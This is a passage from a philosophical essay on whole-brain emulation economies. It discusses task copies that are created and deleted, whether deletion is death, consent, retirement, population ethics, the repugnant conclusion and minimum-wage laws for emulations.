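Choosing is the easiest to defend. The lawyer loved drafting before any employer had a use for it, much as a violinist loves music before an orchestra hires her. A lender didn't give her those tastes, even if he starts each copy because they make him money. The defense gets weaker if he selects repeatedly. Suppose the clan's members diverge, and every few months he makes new copies only of the most devoted one. After enough rounds, he would have shaped the workers' devotion, as breeders shaped Labradors'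 love of fetching.

Employers could shape new minds by raising emulated children. Hanson expects that developers would scan promising young children soon after the first adults, and an employer could bring one up to love leases. Bales opens his paper with the servant-caste babies in Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose keepers show them flowers and then give them electric shocks so that they will grow up hating nature, since loving it would not keep factories busy. Ordinary parents shape their children's tastes too, and Petersen sees this as a reason to allow designed desires. Bales suspects that a child can remain autonomous if whoever picks her goals cares about her flourishing and leaves her plenty of freedom in how to pursue them. Unlike a good parent, an employer who needs 100,000 lawyers has little reason to do either.

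Altering workers is the hardest practice to defend, and Petersen's argument doesn't cover it. He suggests that people object to designed desires partly because they confuse them with brainwashing, in which the victim already has other desires. An employer who edited a lawyer to stop her missing her husband would be brainwashing her. The employer might reply that he edited a paused copy before it first ran, and so made a new person rather than altering one. But the copy would remember loving her husband, and if the original would have refused the edit, it seems wrong to say that nobody's wishes were overridden just because the copy was paused.

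A hedonist wouldn't care which method the employer used if the lawyers felt equally good afterward. She would care whether they actually enjoyed themselves, since a person who never complains may just be resigned. On this account, a worker who feels slightly bad all day and expects nothing better would have a bad life, even if she sincerely said she was content.

A desire theorist who looked only at the lawyer's present desires would also treat the three methods alike. But many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed and had thought about them freely. By that standard, a lawyer who had tried leisure and preferred drafting would be doing well, while Jayamma might not be. A theorist who also gave weight to past desires would say that altering the lawyer harmed her by frustrating what she used to want.

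For an objective list theorist, the result depends on what the lawyer's life contains. A woman who loves drafting has achievement and enjoyment, and perhaps friends at work. If the list includes control over one's own life, and Bales is right that such control depends on history, the chosen lawyer has more of it than a shaped or altered one who feels and behaves the same way. The chosen lawyer might still lack family, play and any knowledge beyond contracts. Her contentment would count toward her welfare, but it would not replace those things, and an employer looking for the cheapest worker might have picked her because she could do without them.

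## Copies made for one task and then deleted

An employer who has found an ideal worker still has to pay for her computer while she is tired, bored or asleep. Shulman described how the employer could avoid this by regularly saving the emulation's state and working out when she was most productive, perhaps at nine in the morning after a good night's sleep. Whenever a short job comes in, he starts a copy from that snapshot to do it. He then deletes her and uses the computer to run a fresh copy for the next job.

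If a job needs more background than the snapshot contains, the employer could let one copy of the contract lawyer spend two days reading about a merger, save her state once she had rested, and start a separate copy from this new snapshot to draft each clause. Each of these copies would know the merger well and would have to work on it for no more than an hour.

### What the employer gains

Suppose a worker is awake and working for 16 hours out of every 24, and on average gets half as much done per hour as she does at her best. These figures are invented. Over the whole day, her output as a share of her peak is

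16/24 × 1/2 = 1/3

A computer that runs only fresh copies gets her peak output all the time, so it does three times as much work. A job that takes 1,000 hours at peak would occupy the ordinary worker's computer for 3,000 hours, or 125 days. With 1,000 fresh copies that each live for one hour, it takes 1,000 hours of computing. At the earlier price of $1,000 a year, the hardware cost falls from about $342 to $114. If the parts of the job don't depend on each other, 1,000 computers could finish it in an hour.

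Each copy would need time to learn what the others had done. If she spent 15 minutes of her hour reading their notes, a computer would do 2.25 times as much work instead of three times, and 40 minutes of reading would eliminate the gain. Shulman thinks the method might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Hanson, who calls these copies "spurs," estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three.

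The employer also loses whatever the deleted copies learned. Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that relying on brief copies of a single emulation could greatly reduce innovation, because nobody would have time to adapt to a particular task. But an employer can keep most of what the copies learn without keeping every copy. A thousand lawyers who each draft a similar clause will mostly learn the same things, so the employer could keep a few and delete the rest. The loss would be greater in work where each task teaches something new, such as research.

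If 100,000 computers ran one-hour copies of the contract lawyer around the clock at human speed, they would create and delete 876 million copies a year. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. Deletions in this one trade would therefore do more than fourteen times as much harm as all human deaths do now if deleting a copy is as bad as an ordinary death, but very little harm if it is no worse than forgetting an hour.

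### Death or forgetting

*Superintelligence 18* summarizes Bostrom's view that employers would often find it convenient to copy an emulation and later turn the copy off, "in a sense killing a person." Hanson instead expects emulations to see this as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember. Shulman credits him with comparing it to waking up after a night of carousing with no memory of it, which people regard as a loss of memories rather than a death.

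This comparison works well for the original emulation, who starts a copy at nine and at ten has a finished clause that she doesn't remember drafting. It works less well for the copy, who is deleted at ten. The woman at the party will wake up the next morning, but a minute before deletion the copy has nothing ahead of her, unless she can count the original's future as her own.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's work suggests that she nearly can. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in survival is having the right psychological links, which he called relation R, rather than being the same person. He called direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, connectedness. He called overlapping chains of strong connectedness continuity. A woman of seventy may have forgotten everything she did at seven, but such a chain still links her to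 that girl. Parfit thought the links must have the right kind of cause, but that any cause might qualify.

Parfit also discussed sleeping pills that leave a person awake for an hour but with no later memory of the second half. He wrote that during that half hour he was on a branch that would soon end, and that in some respects his relation to the man who would wake up was like a relation to someone else. A task copy is in much the same position. Nobody will remember what she thinks after the copy is made, but the original still has nearly all her memories, habits and plans.

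Others would say that once a copy has diverged, she is a separate person with her own future to lose. If the copy gets a toothache, the original doesn't feel it, and knowing that the original feels fine would hardly comfort the copy. The original's later life doesn't continue anything the copy thought or felt. Apart from the finished clause, it would be the same if the copy had never existed.

Parfit's pill is a problem for this view, because the sleeper also loses everything he thought in that half hour. Someone who thinks deletion is a death but the pill is harmless has to say that the sleeper survives because he keeps the same brain. It isn't clear what would play the brain's role for an emulation. The computer can hardly do so, since an employer could run the next copy on the same machine, and few people would think this saved the previous one.

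On either view, what the copy feels during her hour still matters. If a sedative makes a patient forget a painful operation, the pain was still bad while it lasted. A task copy might feel better than an ordinary worker, because she starts rested and stops before she gets bored. A hedonist might prefer an hour of her life to an average waking hour of a tired worker's. But the copy would spend her whole life at work, remembering evenings with friends that she would never have again, and she might spend part of it dreading the end.

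### A copy one hour, one week or one year old

Many philosophers accept the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in a 1970 essay. It holds that death is bad for someone because it takes away the good life she would otherwise have had. If the copied lawyer would have lived another 50 good years, deleting her deprives her of those years. She loses about the same amount whether she has been running for an hour or a year.

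How much a copy loses by being deleted depends on what would have happened to her otherwise. A copy who can't pay for hardware and has no one to support her might have had only a few more days. An employer might argue that the computer would run someone anyway, so deleting one copy to start another doesn't reduce the total amount of life. This is a reasonable answer to someone who cares only about the total, but the deleted copy still loses her future.

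In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argued that we should also consider how strongly a person is linked to the future she would lose. He called the result her time-relative interest in continuing to live. This explains why many people think death is worse for a twenty-year-old than for a newborn. The newborn loses more years, but she has almost no psychological links to the adult she would become.

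An hour-old copy wakes up with an adult's memories, plans and attachments, so unlike a newborn, she has links to her own future that are as strong as anyone's. If only her own future counts, McMahan's approach implies that deleting her after an hour is about as bad for her as deleting her after a year.

Her age makes a big difference only if another copy's future can partly replace hers. Her loss then depends on how much of her mind the surviving copy lacks. The following figures are guesses and assume that each copy would have had another 50 good years if she had not been deleted.

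| Time since copying | Share of her mind that the survivor has | Loss if only her own future counts | Loss if the survivor's future can replace hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 99.9% | 50 years | 18 days |
| One week | 99% | 50 years | 6 months |
| One year | 80% | 50 years | 10 years |

Parfit's view is closer to the one in the last column. McMahan would probably reject that view, because he thought the links that matter depend partly on keeping the same brain.

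Time is also only a rough measure of divergence. A copy who discovers after forty minutes that her client is defrauding pensioners may have more to lose than one who proofreads leases for a month, because she now has a purpose that no other copy shares. Small losses might add up across copies. If each one-hour copy loses 18 days, the 1,000 copies in the earlier job together lose about 50 years, which is as much as a single copy loses on the view that only her own future counts.

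### What surveys of philosophers show

Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an exact replica elsewhere from new matter. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers from 99 leading departments. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of a broader group of 1,785, which added a question about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. The table shows how many philosophers accepted or leaned toward each answer.

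| Case and group | The person survives | The person dies | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransportation, leading departments, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Teletransportation, comparable departments, 2020 | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| Teletransportation, all respondents, 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Uploading, all respondents, 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The first two rows best show how opinion changed, with only a small shift toward death. The larger figure for all respondents in 2020 comes from a broader group and leaves out people who skipped the question or didn't know the topic well enough to answer.

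Some people who answered "death" to the uploading question may have thought an emulation would not be conscious. If we assume emulations are conscious, teletransportation is probably the better comparison, since moving an emulation to another computer doesn't change what kind of thing she is.

But neither question describes a task copy. Shulman notes that the teletransportation question is about a person's "descendants", not two copies of the same ancestor. The traveler's replica remembers everything up to the moment she stepped into the machine, but nobody remembers a task copy's last hour. So some philosophers who think the traveler survives would probably still say that a deleted copy dies.

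Emulations might be much more comfortable with deletion than philosophers are. Shulman expects the best candidates for copying to be productive and to have suitable values and views about personal identity. If emulations were selected partly for these views, their acceptance of deletion would be only weak evidence that it didn't harm them, as with their consent to being copied.

### Consent before the copy exists

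An emulated lawyer might agree at nine o'clock to make a copy of herself that will do one task and be deleted at ten. Both she and the copy will remember agreeing, but the copy may see the agreement differently once she learns that she is the one who will be deleted.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted it as an advantage that copies, unlike human children, can agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. How much this agreement justifies depends on whether the copy and the original are the same person. If they are different people, the original has agreed to someone else's death, so consent is weakest in the case where deletion is most serious. If they are the same person, the consent is the copy's own, but she may also survive as the original, so there is less for it to justify.

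A defender of Hanson could reply that both women developed from the person who made the agreement, and that neither has a better claim to be that person. This is a good reply, and it makes the agreement much more like the copy's own promise than a decision someone else made for her. But even a person's own promise to die doesn't usually allow others to kill her after she changes her mind. A volunteer in a medical trial can withdraw, and most people would think someone who agreed on Monday to die on Tuesday should be able to withdraw too.

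Some emulations might agree to be deleted even if they believed that deletion was death. Shulman compares them to a soldier who is willing to die for her country and would do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. A copy with these values might keep her promise calmly, but she would still be giving up her future, and we could not judge the size of that loss from her willingness to accept it.

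An employer could test whether copies still agreed to deletion at the end of a task by running 1,000 copies from one snapshot, offering each a real chance to continue, and counting how many took it. Because the copies all started out identical, the result would be a good prediction for later copies who did similar work. Even if only two in every 1,000 wanted to continue, about 1.75 million of the 876 million copies in the earlier example would refuse deletion each year. An employer who honored those refusals would have to pay for somewhere to keep them.

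### Storage, slow retirement and merging

Saving these copies instead of deleting them would probably be affordable. If emulations can archive themselves every five subjective minutes, as Hanson estimates, permanently keeping one archive in twelve would preserve the final state of every copy that runs for an hour. Copies made from the same snapshot would differ so little that storing only the differences might be enough.

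A stored copy loses nothing as long as someone eventually restarts her. If nobody does, she has no further experiences, so on the deprivation account she is no better off than a deleted copy. A thief could also steal a stored copy and run her. The main advantage of storage is that people could restart the copies if they later concluded that deletion was a death.

Retirement would let a one-hour copy go on living, but she has hardly any money to pay for it. At the earlier wage of $1,150 a year, she earns 13 cents, and nearly all of it goes to hardware and training. Her share of the $50 premium is about half a cent, which buys three more minutes at the same speed.

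Keeping a retired copy running at a thousandth of human speed would cost $1 a year and give her about nine subjective hours annually. But one computer that runs a fresh copy at human speed every hour produces 8,760 copies a year. Keeping them all in retirement would cost $8,760 a year, almost nine times the cost of the computer they worked on, and adding the next year's copies would double that annual cost. At a millionth of human speed, the first year's copies would cost less than $9 a year in total, but each would experience only about 32 seconds per calendar year.

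An hour of experience costs the same at any speed, so running a retired emulation more slowly only postpones the cost. Postponing it saves money if hardware prices keep falling. If they halved every two years, an hour of retirement would cost about a thousandth as much after twenty years. But the emulation era Hanson describes would be over long before then, and he warns that a slow retiree's life could end early if her civilization became unstable.

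Merging copies would be better for everyone than deleting them, if it worked. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion suggested merging a copy's memories into a similar copy, but didn't know whether this was feasible. Hanson thinks there may be no easy way to combine minds that have adapted to different tasks. Even if engineers found one, the lawyer might end up with a thousand memories of the same hour in different offices. For now, the closest substitute would be for each copy to leave notes, which could record what she learned but not preserve her experience.

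| What happens to a one-hour copy | Cost | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Almost nothing | The earlier snapshot, her finished work and any notes |
| Storage | Space for one saved state | Her whole mind, but no experience unless someone restarts her |
| Retirement at a thousandth of human speed | $1 a year | Her whole mind and about nine hours of experience a year |
| Merging | Unknown | Perhaps her memories, as part of another copy's life |

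In some jobs, a copy learns secrets that she must not remember afterward. Hanson suggests that emulations could use short-lived copies to settle disputes about secrets. Each side puts a copy into a sealed "safe," where one copy can show the other what she knows. Only a yes or no comes out, so one emulation can prove to another that the other would agree if she knew the secret. He also imagines police copies who search private records and report only crimes. Merging or ordinary retirement would defeat the purpose, because the copy would still know the secret. Storage would work only if the people whose secrets she knew trusted that nobody would restart her.

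### Why clans that accept deletion would win business

Clans whose members refuse deletion would have trouble competing with clans that accept it. If a clan that uses fresh copies gets three times as much work from each computer, it can do the contract lawyer's $1,150 of work for about $383. Once competition brings the price down to that level, a lawyer who refuses deletion can't pay for her $1,000 of hardware. Even a 5% gain in work per computer would eliminate her $50 surplus.

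Shulman argues that superorganisms, groups of copies whose members accept being deleted and replaced by the next copy, would dominate an unregulated market and make up most of the population. He expects emulations that cared mainly about their own survival to try to escape.

Accepting deletion would also help a superorganism in other ways. Even if an employer has tested a snapshot for loyalty, copies who run for years may change their minds about whom to serve, while copies who run for an hour have little time to do so. Members who shared the group's aims would also avoid making too many copies of themselves, so the group could recover its training costs without going to court.

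Hanson doubts that superorganisms would grow as large or as dominant as Shulman expects. He points out on Overcoming Bias that organisms and small teams share values closely, while nations and species mostly don't. As parts of a large group adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. He would rely mostly on ordinary contracts instead. The advantage Shulman describes also depends on tasks being short. A clan of researchers who needed years to understand a problem might do better by keeping its members alive.

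Hanson and Shulman both describe economies that delete enormous numbers of short-lived copies, and they disagree more about loyalty than about deletion. The difference matters most to a copy who changes her mind about being deleted. Under Hanson's contracts, someone might enforce the agreement even though she now wants to live. A loyal member of Shulman's superorganism would be less likely to want to live, so her last few minutes would probably be calmer. But if deletion deprives her of 50 years of life, she would lose just as much, and it might not occur to anyone in the clan to object.

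## Whether a vast number of barely good lives makes a good world

Cheap copying could give an emulation economy far more people than are alive today. Suppose most of them had lives only slightly better than no life at all. Population ethicists, who compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, disagree about whether enough of these lives would make a good world.

In one hypothetical world, 10 billion humans each have a lifetime welfare of 80, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 100 is a superb life. In another, 10 trillion emulations each have a lifetime welfare of 1.

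### Adding up the two worlds

On the total view, which Nebel's *Totalism without Repugnance* calls totalism, the better world is the one with more total welfare. The humans' welfare adds up to 800 billion and the emulations' to 10 trillion, so the emulation world is better. On the average view, the better world is the one with more welfare per person, so the human world is better, because its average is 80 times as high.

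On a critical-level view, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some fixed level, which is usually higher than neutral. If the level is 2, each human adds 78 and each emulation subtracts 1. The human world then scores 780 billion and the emulation world minus 10 trillion. This makes the emulation world worse than an empty one, even though every emulation has a life worth living.

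These results depend heavily on how well the emulations live:

| World | Total view | Average view | Critical level of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion humans at 80 | 800 billion | 80 | 780 billion |
| 10 trillion emulations at −0.1 | −1 trillion | −0.1 | −21 trillion |
| 10 trillion emulations at 1 | 10 trillion | 1 | −10 trillion |
| 10 trillion emulations at 3 | 30 trillion | 3 | 10 trillion |
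| 10 trillion emulations at 40 | 400 trillion | 40 | 380 trillion |

Low pay doesn't imply a welfare of 1. A post on the Bayesian Investor blog, *turning the repugnant conclusion into utopia* (2009), pointed out that a software mind could be designed to be very happy with barely enough resources to run. If the emulations' welfare were 40, only the average view would favor the humans. The choice between the total view and a critical-level view therefore matters most if emulations' lives are close to neutral.

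### People who would never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Nobody is harmed by never existing, so a government that stopped people from starting 10 trillion emulations would wrong none of those emulations. Hughes held something like this view when he said that only existing people have rights. He also told Hanson that policy should make future people as happy as possible, although we have no duty to create them.

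This view doesn't necessarily favor the human world. If nobody would exist in both worlds, neither is worse for anyone. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues point out in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021) that there may then be no reason to prefer the smaller population. In practice, some humans would already be alive when someone had to decide whether to allow emulations, so the decision would depend on what happened to them. They might become rich, or they might lose their jobs and own nothing.

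Most people who find this view attractive also think it is bad to create someone whose life is miserable. They would be indifferent to creating 10 trillion emulations at a welfare level of 1 but strongly opposed to creating 10 trillion at −0.1.

How this view applies to copying depends on whether a copy is a new person. If it is, the contract lawyer's copies gain nothing by being created. If the copies are all still her, copying gives an existing person more life, which might benefit her.

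### The repugnant conclusion

The total view implies that the emulation world is better, which is an example of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagined at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life. If the total view is right, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives were barely worth living. Parfit found this very hard to accept, and so have many philosophers since.

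In their debate, Hughes asked Hanson whether the emulation scenario, read as a recommendation, amounted to the Repugnant Conclusion. Hanson replied that the conclusion "has never seemed repugnant to me" and agreed that emulations were a concrete application of it. He favors creating lives worth living partly because he is glad that other people created him. His gratitude is a reason to think that creating someone can benefit her, but it doesn't show how many small benefits would make up for losing a world of excellent lives.

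A stronger argument starts with the 10 billion humans at 80. Suppose that 10 trillion emulations are created at 0.5 and that this raises every human to 81. Everyone who already existed is better off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so it is hard to say the world is worse. Now suppose that everyone moves to a welfare of 1. The humans lose a great deal, but total welfare rises from about 5.8 trillion to about 10 trillion, the average rises from about 0.58 to 1, and everyone is equally well off. If that is also an improvement, a world of 10.01 trillion people at 1 is better than the original 10 billion humans at 80.

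Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, cite a 1989 proof by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng that any plausible way of ranking populations must either imply the repugnant conclusion or reject one of two principles. The first is that adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse if it harms no one. The second is roughly that increasing both total welfare and equality in a population of fixed size makes things better.

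The average view and the critical-level view both reject the principle about adding lives, but they have implications that seem at least as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion. Suppose we must add either emulations with barely good lives or people in misery to the 10 billion humans at 80. Adding 10 trillion emulations at 1 lowers average welfare to about 1.1, while adding 10 billion people at −70 lowers it only to 5, so the average view implies that we should add the people in misery. With a critical level of 2, adding the emulations subtracts 10 trillion from the value of the outcome, while adding 100 billion people at −90 subtracts only 9.2 trillion, so the critical-level view also implies that we should add the people in misery.

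A critical-level view also only moves the original problem to a higher welfare level. If the critical level is 2, the emulation world is better than the human world once each emulation's welfare reaches 2.08. Someone appalled by a vast population with welfare of 1 might not feel much better about one at 2.08.

### Whether a theory has to avoid it

Zuber and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers and economists, argued that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They did not endorse the conclusion or the total view. They disagreed about why a theory need not avoid the conclusion, but each accepted at least one of the reasons they listed.

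Several of those reasons concern whether we should trust our intuitions. Nobody can picture 10 trillion people, and we are bad at seeing how very small amounts add up. We may also compare the worlds by imagining ourselves living in each, and we would rather live at 80 than at 1. That comparison leaves out what most people in the larger world would lose if they never lived, since the smaller world has only one person for every thousand in the larger. We may also hear "barely worth living" and picture a life that is actually bad.

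That last mistake is especially easy to make about emulations. A life at 1 might consist of nothing but mild pleasures, like the short lives of oysters or newborn infants in Nebel's illustration. Another life at 1 might contain friendship, pride in difficult work and long stretches of anxiety that almost cancel them out. Someone who finds a world of contented oysters repugnant may object that the oysters' lives lack anything valuable, and that objection wouldn't apply to an emulated lawyer with friends.

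Huemer goes further in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) and accepts the conclusion, saying that opposition to it rests on "a bare appeal to intuition." This criticism is only partly fair, because anyone who thinks that adding good lives can't make a world worse also relies on an intuition. Parfit himself later called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seemed implausible.

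Spears and Budolfson argue that the repugnant conclusion is unavoidable. They use broader definitions of it and prove that every plausible ranking of populations implies some version. If they are right, the conclusion can't help anyone choose between theories. But someone could still think that the total view implies a much worse version than other theories do.

Another reason some of the group give is that the repugnant conclusion assumes populations can be as large as we like, so a theory that implies it might never recommend anything repugnant in practice. This is reasonable for humans, who need food and land, but much weaker in an economy that can copy workers as fast as it can build computers. A government there that followed the total view might actually have to choose between a smaller, happier population and an enormous one with lives near the neutral level.

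### How fragile the total is

Even if the total view is right, it gives a clear answer only if we know whether the emulations' welfare is positive or negative. Suppose researchers estimate their welfare at 1 but the truth is −0.1. The total falls from 10 trillion to minus 1 trillion, and a world that looked more than twelve times as good as the human one is actually worse than an empty one. The same 1.1-point error in the humans' welfare would change their total by less than 1.5%. No existing method of measuring welfare comes close to distinguishing a life at 1 from one at −0.1.

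The emulations' total welfare is less than the humans' 800 billion whenever the average emulation's welfare is below 0.08, even if that average is still above zero.

Someone who isn't sure could multiply each possible total by its probability. If the emulations are equally likely to be at 3 or at −1, the expected total is still 10 trillion, so a strict follower of the total view would create them. She would also be accepting a 50% chance of creating 10 trillion bad lives. A more cautious person could reasonably want to start with a small population and find out how its members were doing, particularly since she could make more copies later.

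A population with an average welfare of 1 can also include a great deal of suffering. If emulations' welfare followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 42% of them, or 4.2 trillion people, would have lives not worth living. On the total view, this doesn't matter as long as the sum is the same, but it matters to people who think that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. *The weight of suffering* (2022) examines an argument for such a view. The argument relies partly on the principle that adding any number of good lives makes the world worse if enough bad lives come with them. Someone who accepted the argument would care much more about the worst-off emulations than about average welfare.

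### Where zero is

A life at the neutral level is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, but people find that level in different ways. A hedonist could start from moments that feel neither pleasant nor unpleasant and call a life neutral if its pleasures and pains cancel out. A desire theorist might ask whether the person, if she were well informed, would be glad to have lived. An objective list theorist has to decide how much friendship makes up for how much pain.

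These methods can give the same emulation different scores. Suppose she feels slightly bad for most of the day but is proud of her work and sincerely glad to exist. A hedonist might score her life at −1 and a desire theorist at 5. For 10 trillion people like her, the two totals would differ by 60 trillion.

The *Mind and Value Research Agenda*, from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, lists this as an open problem. Philosophers have a limited understanding of what makes a life bad apart from pain and other unpleasant feelings, which may affect our ability to tell whose lives are above zero. Some members of Zuber's group doubt that a "life worth living" has a definite meaning outside a particular context. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether emulations near zero are at 1 or −0.1.

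Life satisfaction surveys don't settle the matter, because they usually ask how satisfied people are, not at what point a life stops being worth living. In the survey of small-scale societies described earlier, the average answer at the least satisfied site was 5.1 out of 10. If 5 is neutral, people there are on average only 0.1 points above it. But someone who rates her life at 4 may be disappointed with it and still be very glad to be alive. If neutral is 2, people at that site are on average 3.1 points above it, and their lives add 31 times as much to the sum.

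Researchers could instead ask people where they would draw the line between a life worth living and one that isn't. The answers would be hard to interpret, since a person judging whether her life is worth living may also be thinking about her children or her fear of dying. Employers choosing whom to emulate would also tend to copy people who value life even when it is hard, and those people would probably set the line low. If these emulations set the line for everyone, the world's score would rise as they replaced everyone else, even if nobody felt any better.

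### Whether a second identical life adds anything

The emulation world's score also assumes that every copy counts. The physicist Adrian Kent questions this with a thought experiment in *Replication Ethics* (2019). A 21-year-old called Alice is dying, and there is just time to scan her brain. Programmers can then run her emulated life many times, or scan other dying people and run each of their lives once. All the lives would be good and would take place in rich virtual worlds sealed off from ours. Every run of Alice's life would be identical, and none of the Alices would know about the others. Scanning one brain costs less than scanning a million, so if every life counts equally, the programmers should run Alice a million times.

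Kent finds it hard to believe that running Alice's life a million times would be as good as giving a million different people one life each. He calls the view that repeating a life is worth less than starting a different one "replication inferiority," and the stronger view that the repeats are worth nothing "replication futility." He says he would be happy to be promised an extra year as an emulation, but little more grateful to learn that the same year would also run on other machines. He adds that it seems unfair to give Alice every life when others could have had one. Fairness is a good reason to choose different people, but it doesn't show that repeating Alice's life would be worthless if nobody else could be scanned.

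In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in the same state have two experiences. If copying a brain in severe pain added no new experience, a hedonist would have no reason to object to it, which is hard to believe. Bostrom also points out that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already. If duplicates added no experience, nobody in such a universe could ever cause any pain or pleasure.

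These arguments are convincing about how many experiences there are, but Kent notes that someone could accept that the second Alice has her own experiences and still think they add no value. That view is very hard to accept for pain. If two identical Alices were in agony and a doctor could stop the pain of only one, it would be wrong for him to do nothing on the grounds that the other would still feel the same pain.

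It seems better to count both repeated pleasure and repeated pain than to count only repeated pain. Almost every life contains some of each, so counting only the repeated pain would make copying look terrible. Suppose a million identical lives each contain 10 points of good and 9 of bad. Counting the good once and the bad a million times gives a total of about minus 9 million, even though each life is worth living.

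The number of emulations a machine is running can be unclear. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer down the middle. Drawing an imaginary line along a wire changes nothing, but once there is insulation along the line, each half can run regardless of what happens to the other, so there are two computers and two streams of experience. If the insulation is imperfect, he thinks there could be a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78. If an employer did every calculation for an emulated lawyer twice to catch errors, the number of lawyers would therefore depend on whether the two sets of circuits could work independently.

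### What this does to a clan of a million

Working emulations would not be exact duplicates, because each would have different clients and conversations, but these differences may add less value than they seem to. Kent argues that if an exact repeat of Alice's life adds nothing, a repeat in which she briefly sees a slightly different shade of red can't add much. Otherwise, someone who wanted to create as many valuable lives as possible could keep running whichever one needs the fewest resources, with trivial changes each time.

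Suppose the emulation world has 10 million clans, each with a million members at a welfare of 1. The table uses the earlier guesses about how much of a copy's mind is new after a week or a year as a rough stand-in for how much her life adds.

| What each extra copy adds | One clan's total | The whole world's total |
|---|---|---|
| A full life | 1,000,000 | 10 trillion |
| 20% of a life (a year apart) | About 200,000 | About 2 trillion |
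| 1% of a life (a week apart) | About 10,000 | About 100 billion |
| Nothing | 1 | 10 million |

The human world scores 800 billion on the total view, so the emulation world is better only if each extra copy adds at least about 8% of a life. Discounting copies also shrinks the emulation world's losses on a critical-level view. If each clan counts as one life and the critical level is 2, the emulation world scores minus 10 million instead of minus 10 trillion.

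Kent suggests that this might be a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion, since lives that are barely worth living may be so drab that they are all alike. A million copies of one lawyer drafting leases might be an example. But two drab lives can still be quite different to the people living them, and nobody has an accepted measure of how similar two lives are. Kent also warns strongly against using such a measure on today's humans, because people could use it to dehumanize groups they dislike. Emulations would face the same danger, since an employer who had mistreated a thousand copies in the same way could claim to have harmed only one person.

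Hanson's view that copies diverge fast enough to count separately seems right for copies who live for years, because each has her own friends and worries. The case for giving copies less weight is strongest when they spend a single hour on nearly the same task.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), a forecast of how many AI systems with mind-like traits will exist, faces the same difficulty because programs can be cloned or forked and needn't stay on one machine. Shiller mostly counts the separate roles that systems fill, but notes that one could measure computation or welfare instead. Someone who holds the total view could similarly add up emulations' welfare hour by hour, without deciding where one person ends and another begins. She would still have to choose between clock time and subjective time, which the Global Priorities Institute treats as an open question. Subjective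 time seems the better choice, since running the same experiences more slowly wouldn't make them worth more.

A critical-level view requires counting people, because each new life adds value only once its welfare passes the critical level. Suppose a year of an emulation's life is worth 1 point of welfare. The 100,000 computers that ran one-hour copies in the earlier example would then produce 100,000 points a year. If each of the 876 million copies is a separate life and the critical level is 2 points, the year's work makes the world worse by about 1.75 billion points. If the copies are branches of one lawyer's life, the same work makes the world better by almost 100,000 points.

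## Laws that could protect emulations inside one country

To protect emulations' welfare, a government could set a minimum wage for them, limit how many copies anyone makes, or restrict what employers do to their copies. Most such laws would reduce the number of emulations, which Hanson considered a drawback and Hughes did not. The laws also have loopholes that don't arise with human workers, and closing one often requires a second law.

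### A minimum wage

In the earlier example of 1,000 scanned lawyers, clients would hire 400,000 copies at $1,150 a year but only 100,000 at $5,000. A minimum wage of $5,000 would give each of those 100,000 an extra $3,850 a year, enough for nearly four more years of running time, but the other 300,000 would never exist. The law would also change the mix of lawyers. Three-quarters of the copies hired without it are of the woman who asks for least. Under a minimum wage, asking for less would not get her more work, because nobody could legally hire her for less than the others.

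An employer could legally get around this. If the minimum applied to a calendar year, he could supply the hardware, run a lawyer at a thousand times human speed, and get a thousand years of work for one year's pay. The minimum would have to apply to each subjective hour. He could also pay her the full $5,000 and then charge her $3,850 more in rent for her computer, so the law would have to limit rents too.

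### Ten thousand hidden copies

Breaking the law could be far more profitable than obeying it. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson imagined that hardware costs $1 a year per emulation and the legal wage is $100 a year. An emulation called John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. If he obeys the law, he pays $1,000,000 a year in wages. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 a year for hardware, plus whatever it costs to hide the computers.

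Human workers can report an employer who cheats them. Hanson presumed that John's copies wouldn't complain, and on their first day they probably wouldn't, since each remembers deciding to do this. After a year of unpaid work, a copy might see John as a rival, or as a man who got rich from the copy's work. At these prices, a $1,000 reward would pay to run an informer for a thousand years. But John controls what his copies can send out of the building, and he can test whether they are likely to inform by giving a few of them a fake chance to do it.

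The higher the legal wage, the more tempting it is for a business to underpay emulations in secret. If inspectors catch one in a hundred of these businesses each year, and hiding the computers costs nothing, the fine has to be a hundred times what the business saves in a year to make cheating unprofitable on average.

| Legal wage | Lawful cost of 10,000 workers | Cost with hidden copies | Yearly saving | Fine needed |
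|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| $10 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $9 million |
| $100 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $990,000 | $99 million |

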